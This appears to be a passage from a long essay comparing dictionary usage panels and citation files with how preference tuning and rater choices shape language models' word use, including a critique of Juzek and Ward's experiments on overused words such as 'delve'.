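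Educated Americans probably didn't become so much stricter in the meantime. Leonard's question probably explains part of the gap, because he asked about observed usage and counted informal English as acceptable. But the judges were also different. Leonard relied heavily on teachers, while American Heritage chose eminent writers, some of whom had publicly attacked *Webster's Third*. The sentences differed too, since "Did they leave any message?" sounds like conversation, while the sentence about criticism could come from an essay. To measure the effect of the question alone, someone would have to split one panel randomly in half and ask each half one of the two questions about the same sentences.

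A British survey by William Mittins and colleagues, published in 1970, dealt with the difference between formal and informal English more directly. According to Ebner, 457 people, most of them in education, judged 55 usages. For nearly all of these, they said separately whether the usage was acceptable in formal writing, formal speech, informal writing and informal speech, or entered a question mark if they were unsure. This design lets someone accept "ain't I?" in conversation and reject it in an essay without seeming inconsistent.

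Mittins and colleagues limited five of the usages to situations they thought suitable. They asked about "go slow", for example, only in informal speech and writing, because they believed nobody would use it formally. They later regretted this decision as too hasty, because leaving out the formal situations had made it impossible for respondents to tell them they were wrong.

Judges can also choose between two forms instead of approving or rejecting one. Ebner mentions a series of questionnaires in the journal *English Today* in which Pam Peters asked readers to choose between pairs such as "aging" and "ageing". Because only the spelling differs, the reader's choice is easy to interpret.

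### Choosing between whole texts

Raters who compare model answers also choose between two options, but the options usually differ in many ways. Nobody underlines a word for them or asks whether it is acceptable. A rater may slightly prefer answers containing "underscore" without noticing the word, and the developer may be unaware of this preference.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether such preferences could explain why language models overuse certain words. They first compared the Base version of Llama 3.2, a small open model made by Meta, with the Instruct version, which had also gone through preference tuning. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and had them write the rest. Each version wrote more than two million words.

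The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base. For "underscore" as a verb, the figures were 124.9 and 4.3. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base did, and Instruct also used 813 of them significantly more often than the scientists who wrote the real second halves.

The comparison shows that something in Llama's later training made these words more common, but not that raters caused the increase. Instruct had also been trained on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and for safety. Juzek and Ward argue that neither is known to cause overuse of words. This now looks doubtful, because *The One-Word Census* found that supervised fine-tuning alone greatly narrowed another model's choices. The raters' role therefore needed a separate test.

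For that test, Juzek and Ward gave each word a score based on how much more often Instruct used it:

score = (1/1,000) × 100 × (frequency in Instruct − frequency in Base) / frequency in Base

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The word "of", with an increase of 2%, scores only 0.002, while "underscore" scores about 2.8 and "nuanced" about 8.3.

These scores are unreliable for words that Base hardly ever used. At 0.6 per million, "nuanced" appeared only once or twice in Base's output, and one more appearance would have cut its score by a third or a half. The method also picked up some irrelevant words. "Radar" scored highly because a few of the original abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject.

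Juzek and Ward then had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. They removed versions that were too long or too short, along with any that contained notorious words such as "delve" or "realm", which left 8,710. From these they picked 30 pairs. The two texts in each pair covered the same study and were almost equal in length, but had very different scores. The high-scoring texts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. Ordinary pairs would have differed much less, so Juzek and Ward would have needed far more ratings to detect any preference.

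They recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They chose people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, because technology companies often hire raters in that region. Ninety percent were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia. The participants' average age was 30, and they earned about $15 an hour. Each participant saw 20 of the experimental pairs and said which text they preferred overall. Each also saw five other pairs that tested attention or language ability. In two of these, the text contained a hidden instruction to click the left button.

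Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half their participants for failing quality checks. Of these, 11 had rated too few pairs, 158 had not followed both hidden instructions and 18 had repeatedly answered too fast to have read much of the text. This left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 for each pair.

The remaining participants chose the text with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report that the difference from an even split is statistically significant. Their main test treats the ratings as 4,039 independent choices, although they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. They present a regression that allows for differences between people and pairs as confirmation, but the significance they report for it is for a difference from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The regression's published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points, so the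 true preference could be anywhere from roughly 49% to 55%. The result leans in the direction Juzek and Ward expected, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest.

A real preference of this size would still matter, because training can magnify small differences between the answers that raters choose.

Participants chose the high-scoring text only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data. Judging from the percentages, only about eight pairs contained the word, so the result could easily be chance. The scoring method may also have contributed. A single "nuanced" adds more to a text's score than the average total score of the high-scoring texts, so some of these pairs may have differed in little else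 that raters would like.

Juzek and Ward acknowledge other limits. They studied only English and one family of models. The high-scoring texts may have had other features that participants liked, such as a certain kind of sentence, although the researchers looked for these and found no clear pattern. They also could not reproduce raters' real working conditions, partly because it would be unethical to underpay people or put them under stress.

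### The earlier experiment on "delve"

The 2025 experiment improved on an earlier one that gave unclear results. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in medical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. They then had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred.

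After exclusions, Juzek and Ward had 607 ratings of these pairs, or about 20 for each. Participants leaned slightly towards the abstracts without the overused words, but the overall preference was not significant. In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its opening sentence, and participants chose the other one about 58% of the time. In the rest, they chose the abstract without the overused words about 48% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

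Juzek and Ward blame some of this on their method. They had prompted ChatGPT to use particular words, which could make an abstract worse. An abstract that has to include "surpasses" will read oddly if nothing in the study surpasses anything else. In 2025 they avoided this problem by having Llama write without required words and selecting from the results. They also collected more than six times as many ratings.

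The researchers suspect that some participants in the 2024 experiment had already learned to associate "delve" with AI, because complaints about the word had spread on social media that spring. The people who rated answers for the first version of ChatGPT did so before those complaints and had no such reason to avoid the word. A rating experiment held now can't show what they thought of "delve", and the 2025 experiment left the word out. So although "delve" is the best-known example of an overused word, neither experiment shows that raters ever liked it.

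### Age, dialect and hurried reading

If raters do favour certain words, their age might be the reason. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young and that almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Young people may like words that are on the rise, in which case preference tuning would be speeding up an ordinary change between generations. The participants in both experiments averaged about 30, which fits this explanation, but neither experiment had an older group to compare them with.

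Others have suggested that raters favour words that are common in their own variety of English. In 2024, Juzek and Ward checked their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and did not find them to be especially common in any variety. However, most of these collections contain only about a million words each. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in the medical abstracts of 2020, and at that rate each collection would typically contain one example or none. The check is more informative for the words on the list that are used more often. The 2025 experiment can't answer the question either, because it had no participants from Britain or the United States.

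Juzek and Ward themselves suggested in 2024 that rushed and underpaid raters use certain words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word is quicker than assessing an argument. This seems the most plausible of the three explanations, since it would apply to raters of any age or nationality. It is also consistent with so many participants missing a hidden instruction in 2025, even though they were better paid than many raters.

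But Juzek and Ward excluded those careless readers, the people this explanation is mainly about. Excluding them makes sense for most research, but here it may have removed much of the effect. If hurried readers rely on impressive words, the excluded participants should have favoured the high-scoring texts more strongly than the careful readers did. If they were clicking at random, they should have split about evenly. Comparing the two groups' choices would be an easy first test.

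Careful readers might also judge a text's quality by its words if they don't understand the subject. Someone with no medical training can spend a minute reading two medical abstracts and still have little except the style to judge them by.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary age, variety of English and reading time independently. For example, they could recruit younger and older people in Nigeria and Britain, and randomly give half of each group 15 seconds per pair and the other half unlimited time. The two texts in a pair should differ only in a few words, such as "underscores" in one and "shows" in the other, so that differences in content or sentence structure can't affect the choice.

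| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Age | Younger raters favour the overused words more than older raters do, in both countries and at both speeds |
| Dialect | Raters in one country favour the words more than raters of the same age in the other, at both speeds |
| Hurried reading | Raters of every age and in both countries favour the words more when they have only 15 seconds |

More than one of these could be true. The researchers could also add a group of doctors. If the doctors favoured the words less than other people did even without a time limit, this would suggest that people rely on style when they can't judge the content.

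The experiment would have to be large. If one group chose the overused words 52.4% of the time and another 50%, researchers would need about 6,800 ratings from each group, or 13,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many as Juzek and Ward had in 2025, and the real number would be higher because this calculation treats every rating as independent. But each rating could count towards all three comparisons, because every rater has an age, a country and a time limit.

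The researchers could also underline the differing words for some of the raters, as Leonard did for his judges. If people favoured "underscores" when they didn't notice it but rejected it when it was underlined, a usage panel and a pool of raters could reach opposite verdicts on the word even if both groups had the same members.

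## How votes become a rule

When the first American Heritage panel voted on "Hopefully, we shall complete our work in June", 44% accepted the sentence. The editors could print that figure, but preference tuning can turn a vote this close into something like a ban on "hopefully" in a language model's output.

### Percentages, majorities and labels

The 1969 edition of the dictionary gave the panel's opinions as percentages and quoted some of the panellists. Isaac Asimov called "balding" "distasteful but necessary", which is hard to count as a vote for or against. David Skinner reports in the Washington Examiner that the editors of the second edition, in 1982, replaced the percentages with "majority" or "minority" and cut the panellists' comments.

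A majority can be narrow or overwhelming. On the first panel, 61% rejected "Fifty states comprise the union" and 95% rejected the singular "their own". Writers need to know how large the majority is. Suppose someone sends a memo to ten people whose opinions are independent. If 10% of readers in general dislike a form in the memo, the chance that at least one of the ten dislikes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If 40% of readers dislike it, the chance is over 99%. In both cases, a dictionary that reported only majorities would describe the form as acceptable to most people.

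Labels leave out even more. The first edition explained that "irregardless" was a double negative and acceptable only if the writer was clearly joking. The second edition just called it "nonstandard". The online dictionary Wordnik uses American Heritage definitions without the usage notes, and its entry for "hopefully" mentions a "usage problem" without explaining it.

Skinner compared half of the first edition's usage notes with the second edition and found that the editors had dropped about 40% of them. For example, the panel had split 55 to 45 over "The college boasts one of the finest auditoriums in New York", and the editors printed it in the second edition as an ordinary example sentence.

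The third edition, in 1992, brought back many of the percentages and sometimes broke them down, for example by reporting women's and men's votes on "man" separately. Exact figures can also correct people's impressions of how common their own usage is. Geoffrey Nunberg told the Stanford University News Service that the panel had split about evenly over which syllable of "harass" to stress, and that each side claimed to be a beleaguered minority.

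### What the editors did with the votes

The editors did not have to follow the panel, and more than half of the usage notes in the 1971 printing did not report its opinions. Alma Graham, the executive editor, wrote of the panel in a 1973 memo, "We report, but do not always endorse, their findings."

In 1982, the editors sometimes overruled the panel without telling the reader. Despite the 95% vote against "their own", they argued for singular "they" in a new five-paragraph note at "everyone" and never mentioned the panel. Most panellists still rejected a similar use in 1996, so the editors weren't simply anticipating the panel's next vote. They also dropped a note in which 84% of the panel had insisted that "bimonthly" means only "every two months", and gave "every two weeks" as a second meaning. Listing both meanings was right for readers, who will meet both, but the dropped note could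 have helped a writer announcing a bimonthly meeting.

The 1982 note on "everyone" gave readers only the editors' case. The third edition's note on "hopefully" was better. It reported that 80% of the panel rejected "Hopefully, the measure will be adopted". Nunberg thought people should know this, but should also know that reputable publications often use the word this way and that the grammatical arguments against it "don't hold water". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the fifth edition also reports strong opposition on the panel, but says the word is popular because it is useful. Readers of either "hopefully" note can side with the panel or the editors.

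### From choices to scores

Developers of language models usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores, or rewards. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and if A scores 1 higher than B, the probability is about 73%.

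The formula also works backwards, so if a share P of raters prefers A, the difference between the scores is ln(P/(1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. For the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward found for texts with more of the overused words, the odds are 0.524/0.476, or about 1.1 to 1. The difference between the scores is therefore about 0.096, which is small enough to show that the vote was close.

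That information can disappear when the developer trains the model to earn high scores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another. If training only maximised the average score, the model would do best by always giving the first answer. They call this "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of tuning methods, notes that it most affects groups underrepresented among the raters.

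To limit this and other distortions, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training then aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. At the best possible result, shifting a little probability from one answer to another would add exactly as much penalty as reward. This gives the formula for the tuned policy, "policy" being the field's term for the probabilities with which a model gives its possible answers:

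π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

- π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to a particular prompt.
- π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it.
- r(y) is the answer's reward, and exp is the exponential function.
- β (beta) is a positive number that the developer chooses. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

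### How a small preference grows

When we compare two answers, Z cancels out. The tuned model's odds of giving A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). A 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6, when β is 0.1, and by about 122 when β is 0.02.

The table shows how often a tuned model would use a form if the starting model used it half the time. The first two rows use the panel's acceptance rates, 16% for "ain't I?" in speech and 44% for "hopefully", as if they were rates of preference between two answers.

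| Share of raters who prefer the form | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% ("ain't I?") | 16% | about 1 in 16 million | practically never |
| 44% ("hopefully") | 44% | 8% | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52.4% (overused words) | 52.4% | 72% | 99% |

The smaller values of β are realistic. *ECHO* (2026) uses 0.12 to tune models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tests values around 0.01.

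Sampling error grows in the same way. Juzek and Ward's result is compatible with a true preference between about 49% and 55%. At a β of 0.02, a preference of 49% would reduce the use of the form from 50% to 12%, while 55% would raise it above 99.9%. An error of three points hardly matters in a dictionary's usage note, but here it could decide which form the model mostly produces.

The result also depends on how often the starting model uses each form. Suppose it uses a form only 10% of the time and 52.4% of raters prefer that form. At a β of 0.1, the tuned model would use it about 23% of the time, so most answers would still contain the form that fewer raters preferred. At a β of 0.02, it would use the preferred form 93% of the time. If the raters split evenly, the figure would stay at 10%, the rate set by the training corpus and sample answers.

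This illustration is idealised. Panellists who accepted "ain't I?" were not choosing it over "aren't I?", and many may have preferred the latter. A single disputed word would also normally have much less effect on a rater's choice between whole answers than the many overused words in Juzek and Ward's texts did.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it, because the target itself is distorted. When the researchers in *ECHO* trained base models for up to six times the basic amount, 14 of 17 model families collapsed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards only mark answers as valid or invalid, a small β can push a model towards ever fewer answers if the model can't reproduce the ideal policy exactly.

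### Whether released models are this one-sided

Tests of released models have found something similar in advice rather than usage. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* asked 25 models to choose between two courses of action, 20 times for each scenario. Where people were evenly divided, more than 90% of a typical model's answers favoured the same action. In 20 coin flips, the more common side would come up about 59% of the time on average. Answers from ten models also agreed with each other at least 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, but that doesn't explain why they kept choosing the same one.

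This doesn't show that preference tuning was the cause, and not every model is so uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models, on some tasks, produce outputs that are more varied than the human texts they are supposed to resemble.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that a model's description of how opinion is divided matches people's real opinions more closely than the probabilities behind its own answers do. A model might therefore write a fair usage note on "hopefully" and still almost never use the word.

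### Ways to keep the disagreement

One option is to leave disagreements unresolved in the training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related topics. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The researchers then tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating did. Using only the ratings on which everyone agreed worked worst, probably in part because this threw away most of the data.

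Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, although it hides who disagreed. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come mostly from recording how toxic an answer seemed to people. Averaging is less useful for choosing words, because there is no midpoint between "he" and "they". *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. By the formula above, the tuned model would then keep whatever tendency it had before tuning.

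Modelling individual raters avoids this. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of reward functions and describes each rater as a weighted mixture of them. For instance, a rater might be 70% a function that favours formality and 30% one that favours brevity. The method then assembles a jury from these simulated raters. Many such methods need each user to compare some answers first, but *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that, without these comparisons, its method matched the best of the similar methods it tested.

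In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and weight them so that the split among the models matches the split among the raters. This doesn't require knowing which rater made which choice. If 60% of raters prefer "their" to "his or her", reward models with 60% of the total weight should too. The developer tunes a separate language model on each reward model and can then show users several answers, pick the model that suits a user's stated preference, or choose one at random according to the weights.

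Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can closely match the raters' votes, but the set may still misrepresent the raters themselves. If half the raters accept "hopefully" and half accept singular "they", you can't tell from the totals whether these are the same people, so one of the reward models could combine preferences that hardly any rater holds together.

Developers can also train a model directly on the spread of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small Llama model, using a set of 1,506 survey questions. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match. But when Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost much of its ability to write creatively.

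*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes how to train a model to produce each outcome at a target rate. An answer's reward is twice the difference between the target share for its outcome and that outcome's share among the model's other answers. Suppose "ain't I?" should appear 16% of the time but appears in only 5% of the other answers. An answer that uses it gets a reward of 2 × (0.16 − 0.05) = 0.22, and one that uses the alternative gets −0.22. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Its probability of heads fell from 68% before training to 4% afterwards, with little loss of general ability. To use this method for disputed forms, a developer would have to set a target for each one, much as a dictionary's editors choose which words need a note.

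It may be more practical to make models better at picking up a user's preferences from the conversation. If a user pastes in three emails spelled with "colour", for example, the model should use that spelling in a fourth. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models adapt to examples in a prompt, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on series of examples from the same person or source, so that it learns to infer what the next one should look like. The resulting models usually adapted about as well as the base models, and sometimes better.

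### The case for a single norm

Many people want a dictionary to give them a clear answer. In 1956, Austin Dobbins, an English professor, looked up ten informal words in two American dictionaries. One labelled five of them slang, including "corny" and "boondoggle", and left the other five unlabelled, including "snide" and "slush fund". The other dictionary did the reverse. Dobbins asked how a student was supposed to know which words to keep out of formal writing. A student might reasonably prefer one consistent rule to an accurate account of the disagreement.

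Consistency also makes a text easier to read. If a report changes from "color" to "colour" halfway through, readers may stop to wonder whether the change means something, or whether anyone checked the figures. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* acknowledges that users value consistent answers, and it doesn't argue that an assistant should choose its advice at random in proportion to public opinion. But it raises the concern that a model used by millions of people will push them all in the same direction. Users' wish for consistency can't explain why models from different companies agree so often, because nobody needs two companies' models to give the same answer.

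Too much variety can also cause problems. When Xiao and colleagues first trained a model to match its raters' preferences exactly, it produced text that hardly read like human language, so they had to restrict the method to answers that were already reasonably likely under the starting model. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

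Every reader of the usage note learns that 16% of the panel accepted "ain't I?" in speech. A model that matched this percentage by using the phrase in 16% of its answers would give some users a form that most of the panel rejected, without warning them. The model would be more helpful if it kept to one form within a document and chose that form based on the user's own writing or the intended audience. When neither indicates which form to use, the model could use the one that fewer readers are likely to dislike and mention the dispute if the user asks.

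## Counting usage instead of asking for opinions

Editors who don't trust a panel's opinions can look at what people write and say instead. Their usual evidence is the citation, a short quotation that shows a word in use, with a note of its source. With citations, editors don't have to choose judges or word questions, but someone still has to decide what to read and copy. Developers who collect text for a language model make the same decisions on a far larger scale.

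### Merriam's citation files

G. & C. Merriam, now Merriam-Webster, kept its citations on paper slips. According to *Humanities*, someone there filed a slip in January 1917 for "atomic bomb", meaning the explosion of an atom, and marked it "fanciful". *Webster's Third* included a definition of "A-bomb" in 1961.

Time's report on the new dictionary, *Vox Populi, Vox Webster*, says that amateur "word watchers" searched novels, menus, labels and ticket stubs for new usages. The head of Merriam's shipping department noticed "piggyback" in its railway-freight sense. Editors recorded each usage on slips, and once a word had enough slips, they consulted some of the company's 200 outside specialists. One chemist took more than six years to work through 12,790 terms. Time puts the collection at 6.2 million slips, while Humanities reports that Merriam claimed over ten million.

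These files were good evidence that a word existed and of what people meant by it, but weaker evidence of how common it was, because people looking for new usages pass over familiar ones.

### Gove's labels

Philip Gove, the editor of *Webster's Third*, removed 250,000 old entries to make room for more than 100,000 new words. He also cut back the labels. *Webster's Second*, the 1934 edition, had marked words with labels such as "incorrect", "erroneous", "humorous" and "ludicrous". *Humanities* reports that Gove kept only "slang", "nonstandard", "substandard", "obsolete" and "archaic", and used the disapproving ones sparingly. He expected the quotations in an entry to show readers where a word belonged, but he didn't explain this in the dictionary's introduction.

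One of the labels Gove dropped was "colloquial". Editors had used it for words that belonged to conversation, but many readers took it to mean "regional" or "wrong". In *But what's a dictionary for?* (the Atlantic, May 1962), the usage writer Bergen Evans argued that the label made words seem inferior when they might be the best ones for an informal remark. Evans also claimed that Gove had dropped only this label out of about twenty. According to Humanities, Gove dropped many more, so the critics had noticed a real change.

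The old labels had not been very reliable either. David Skinner points out in *The Story Behind the Most Controversial Dictionary Ever* that *Webster's Second* labelled "ballyhoo" slang even as President Franklin Roosevelt was using it in a national radio address.

### The entry for "ain't"

Gove wrote the usage note on "ain't" himself. He warned that many people disapproved of the word and that it was more common in less educated speech. He added that many cultivated speakers in most parts of the United States used it in speech, especially in "ain't I".

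Merriam's public relations firm misquoted the entry and made a slightly revised treatment look like a break with tradition. Time's report likewise quoted the words about cultivated speakers but left out the disapproval. By the time Merriam issued a correction, newspapers had printed dozens of jokes and headlines about the word.

When critics pressed Gove for the evidence behind his wording, he replied, "There is no large file of evidence being withheld." The dictionary was built on millions of citations, but its most notorious entry rested largely on its editor's judgement. The citation files may not have helped much, because word watchers worked mainly from print and the note was about speech.

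### The attack and the defence

Editors at the New York Times warned that Webster's Third would "accelerate the deterioration" of English. In the Atlantic, Wilson Follett, who wrote a usage guide, called its editors "saboteurs" and its publication "a very great calamity". Dwight Macdonald wrote in the New Yorker that they had "made a sop of the solid structure of English", as New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) recalls. The American Heritage Company then tried to buy Merriam in 1964 but failed, and Encyclopaedia Britannica bought the firm instead. The dictionary sold well, with 44 printings and more than two million copies, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* (1994).

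Many of the charges were false, and the critics could easily have checked them. The American Bar Association's journal complained that "irregardless" now counted as a legitimate word, but Gove had labelled it "nonstandard". Life magazine's editors said they would keep using *Webster's Second* and condemned "finalize", which that dictionary listed without a warning. They also accused Gove of treating "enormity" as a synonym for "enormousness", though he had pointed out the difference in his definitions.

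Macdonald blamed structural linguistics, an academic school that studied languages as systems. As proof, he attributed to Gove five principles, including "All usage is relative", that came from a 1952 volume on teaching English. Gove had quoted them in a newsletter article about the teaching of grammar. According to Humanities, linguistics influenced Gove's dictionary only in its treatment of pronunciation.

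The linguist James Sledd listed Macdonald's errors in detail, but he published the list in the proceedings of an ethnological society. Macdonald's piece had appeared in the New Yorker, which sold nearly 450,000 copies.

Evans answered the newspapers by counting usages in the issue of the New York Times that endorsed *Webster's Second*. He found 153 words, phrases and constructions that were in the new dictionary but not the old one, and 19 more that the old one condemned. A Washington Post editorial headed "Keep Your Old Webster's" told readers to "hang on to it", but *Webster's Second* didn't include that phrase in the sense the editorial used.

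This shows that a modern newspaper could not have kept to a dictionary from 1934, but not that the editors were wrong to want labels. Many of the 153 items were presumably just names for new things, and a journalist can deliberately use an informal phrase and still want a dictionary to label it informal.

### The guidance that readers wanted

The critics had a better case on labels, and some of the dictionary's defenders agreed. Sledd thought the labels inadequate, and The American Scholar's *Philip Gove and "Our Word"* notes that other supporters also found the usage guidance weak. Evans approved of dropping the label "colloquial" but conceded that this might have been a mistake.

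Evans gives the example of "wise up", meaning to inform or become informed, which Gove left unlabeled but Evans thought sounded like slang. After finding quotations from the Wall Street Journal and a Washington newsletter, Evans concluded that the phrase was respectable and that he was behind the times, but swore he would never use it. As a confident native speaker, he could weigh the quotations against his own sense of the language, while someone still learning English would have only the quotations.

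The missing labels could also do harm. *Webster's Third* generally treated ethnic terms much better than its predecessor had, but one of its definitions of the noun "jew" was "a person believed to drive a hard bargain". The entry didn't warn that this might offend anyone, although the entry for the corresponding verb did. A citation shows only that someone used the word in this sense, not how a Jewish reader felt about it.

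Gove would probably have accepted much of this. Language Log's *Webster's Second and Webster's Third* describes a 1963 article in which he adopted other scholars' definitions of good English. In one of them, Sumner Ives recommends whatever language is customary in a given context, "provided this current use does not bring unwelcome attention". To apply that definition, an editor needs to know which usages bring unwelcome attention, and citations rarely show this.

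### Marckwardt and Walcott's check

Albert Marckwardt and Fred Walcott had already compared opinions about English with recorded usage in 1938. They looked mostly in the Oxford English Dictionary for evidence that people had used the 230 expressions from Sterling Leonard's survey. Otsuki prints their conclusion about each expression.

Leonard's judges had disagreed about whether 121 of the expressions were established or illiterate. Marckwardt and Walcott classed 106 of these as literary or colloquial English, including specifically American uses, and six as dialect. They found no record of the other nine. They classed "I suppose I'm wrong, ain't I?" as colloquial English and "That ain't so" as dialect, which is roughly the distinction Gove would draw in 1961.

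The result suggests that the judges were stricter than educated usage, but the test was generous, since a single nineteenth-century citation in the Oxford dictionary was enough to make an expression "literary". "You are older than me" qualified, with support from Shakespeare, Richardson and Byron. So did "Hadn't you ought to ask your mother?" and "They swang their partners in the reel", although both the linguists and the judges as a whole had rated them illiterate. Of the 38 expressions that both groups rated illiterate, 12 were classified as literary or colloquial.

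One citation can refute the claim that no good writer ever used a form, but it can't show that the form was usual or that readers of the time accepted it.

Otsuki repeated the exercise with dictionaries, grammars and usage guides published after 1955, and classed 103 of the 121 disputed expressions as standard. The result is limited as confirmation because the sources, which included both *Webster's Third* and Follett's usage guide, were partly collections of opinion.

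### Who read for the Oxford dictionary

Marckwardt and Walcott could find only what the Oxford dictionary's readers had copied down. Most were volunteers, who sent in quotations on slips from the late 1850s onwards. James Murray, who became editor in 1879, asked them to note every word that struck them as rare, obsolete, new or peculiar. He also asked for ordinary words, but readers noticed the odd ones more. Murray complained that he had about 50 quotations for "abusion", an obsolete word, and fewer than five for "abuse". Anyone estimating frequency from those slips would have concluded that "abusion" was ten times as common.

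The readers also covered some periods better than others. American scholars had agreed to read eighteenth-century literature, but Murray reported in 1879 that they had mostly not done so. The gap persisted in the finished dictionary, where the editors quoted far more from the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

They also preferred literature. The second edition, of 1989, has about 33,000 quotations from Shakespeare out of some 2.4 million, or one in every 73. They quoted far more men than women, too. The scholar Charlotte Brewer has studied these preferences, and Examining the OED's *Bibliography* lists her work on eighteenth-century quotations, literary sources and female authors. The imbalance between the sexes is partly because women had more difficulty getting published. But the readers and editors also chose among the books that women did publish, and they were less likely to read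 a private letter than a poem.

A form's absence from the quotations is therefore weak evidence that people didn't use it, though this doesn't make the quotations false. If a construction was common in eighteenth-century women's letters but rare in poetry, Marckwardt and Walcott might have found no examples and recorded it as archaic or unattested.

### Designing a balanced corpus

Later linguists tried to fix this by deciding in advance how much of each kind of text to collect. The best-known early example is the Brown Corpus, which Henry Kučera and Nelson Francis of Brown University built from American prose first published in 1961, the year of *Webster's Third*. It has 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, in 15 categories such as press reports, religion and romantic fiction. Because Kučera and Francis took samples instead of waiting for someone to notice a word, a use of "abuse" was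 as likely to be collected as a use of "abusion".

Kučera and Francis still had to decide how many samples to include from each category, such as romantic fiction. At a conference in 1963, the participants, Gove among them, each gave an opinion on the right numbers, and the two averaged the answers to get their first set of figures. The opinions of a small panel of experts therefore set the proportions of a corpus meant to replace opinions about usage.

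The mix of speech and print in a corpus can matter more than the counting. Suppose people use a form 1,000 times per million words in conversation and 10 times per million in print. The British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words completed in 1994, is about 10% speech. An accurate count in a corpus with that mix would find the form 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 times per million words. An equally accurate count would find it 505 times per million in a corpus that was half speech and half print, and 10 times per million in one that was all print.

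Most people hear and speak far more words than they read and write, so 10% speech is surely too low if the corpus is supposed to match people's experience of the language. But transcribing speech is expensive. Linguists can work around this by reporting frequencies for speech and print separately, which is also more useful to a writer than a single overall frequency.

### Choosing text for a language model

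A base model resembles a very large citation file. Its developers also decide what goes in, and have often used crude rules to do so.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that disqualify a text. *Webster's Third* had a blocklist of one major word, "fuck". Its editor, Philip Gove, had written an entry noting that people considered the word obscene and usually unprintable. The American Scholar recounts that Merriam's president, Gordon Gallan, ordered him to delete the entry because it might seriously hurt sales. Readers could still find the rest of the dictionary's vocabulary, including nearly all the other swear words.

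A web blocklist removes much more, because one forbidden word usually excludes the whole page. Google researchers used this rule in 2019 to build C4, a large collection of English web pages. Their list of forbidden words came from Shutterstock, an image library, which had compiled it to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions.

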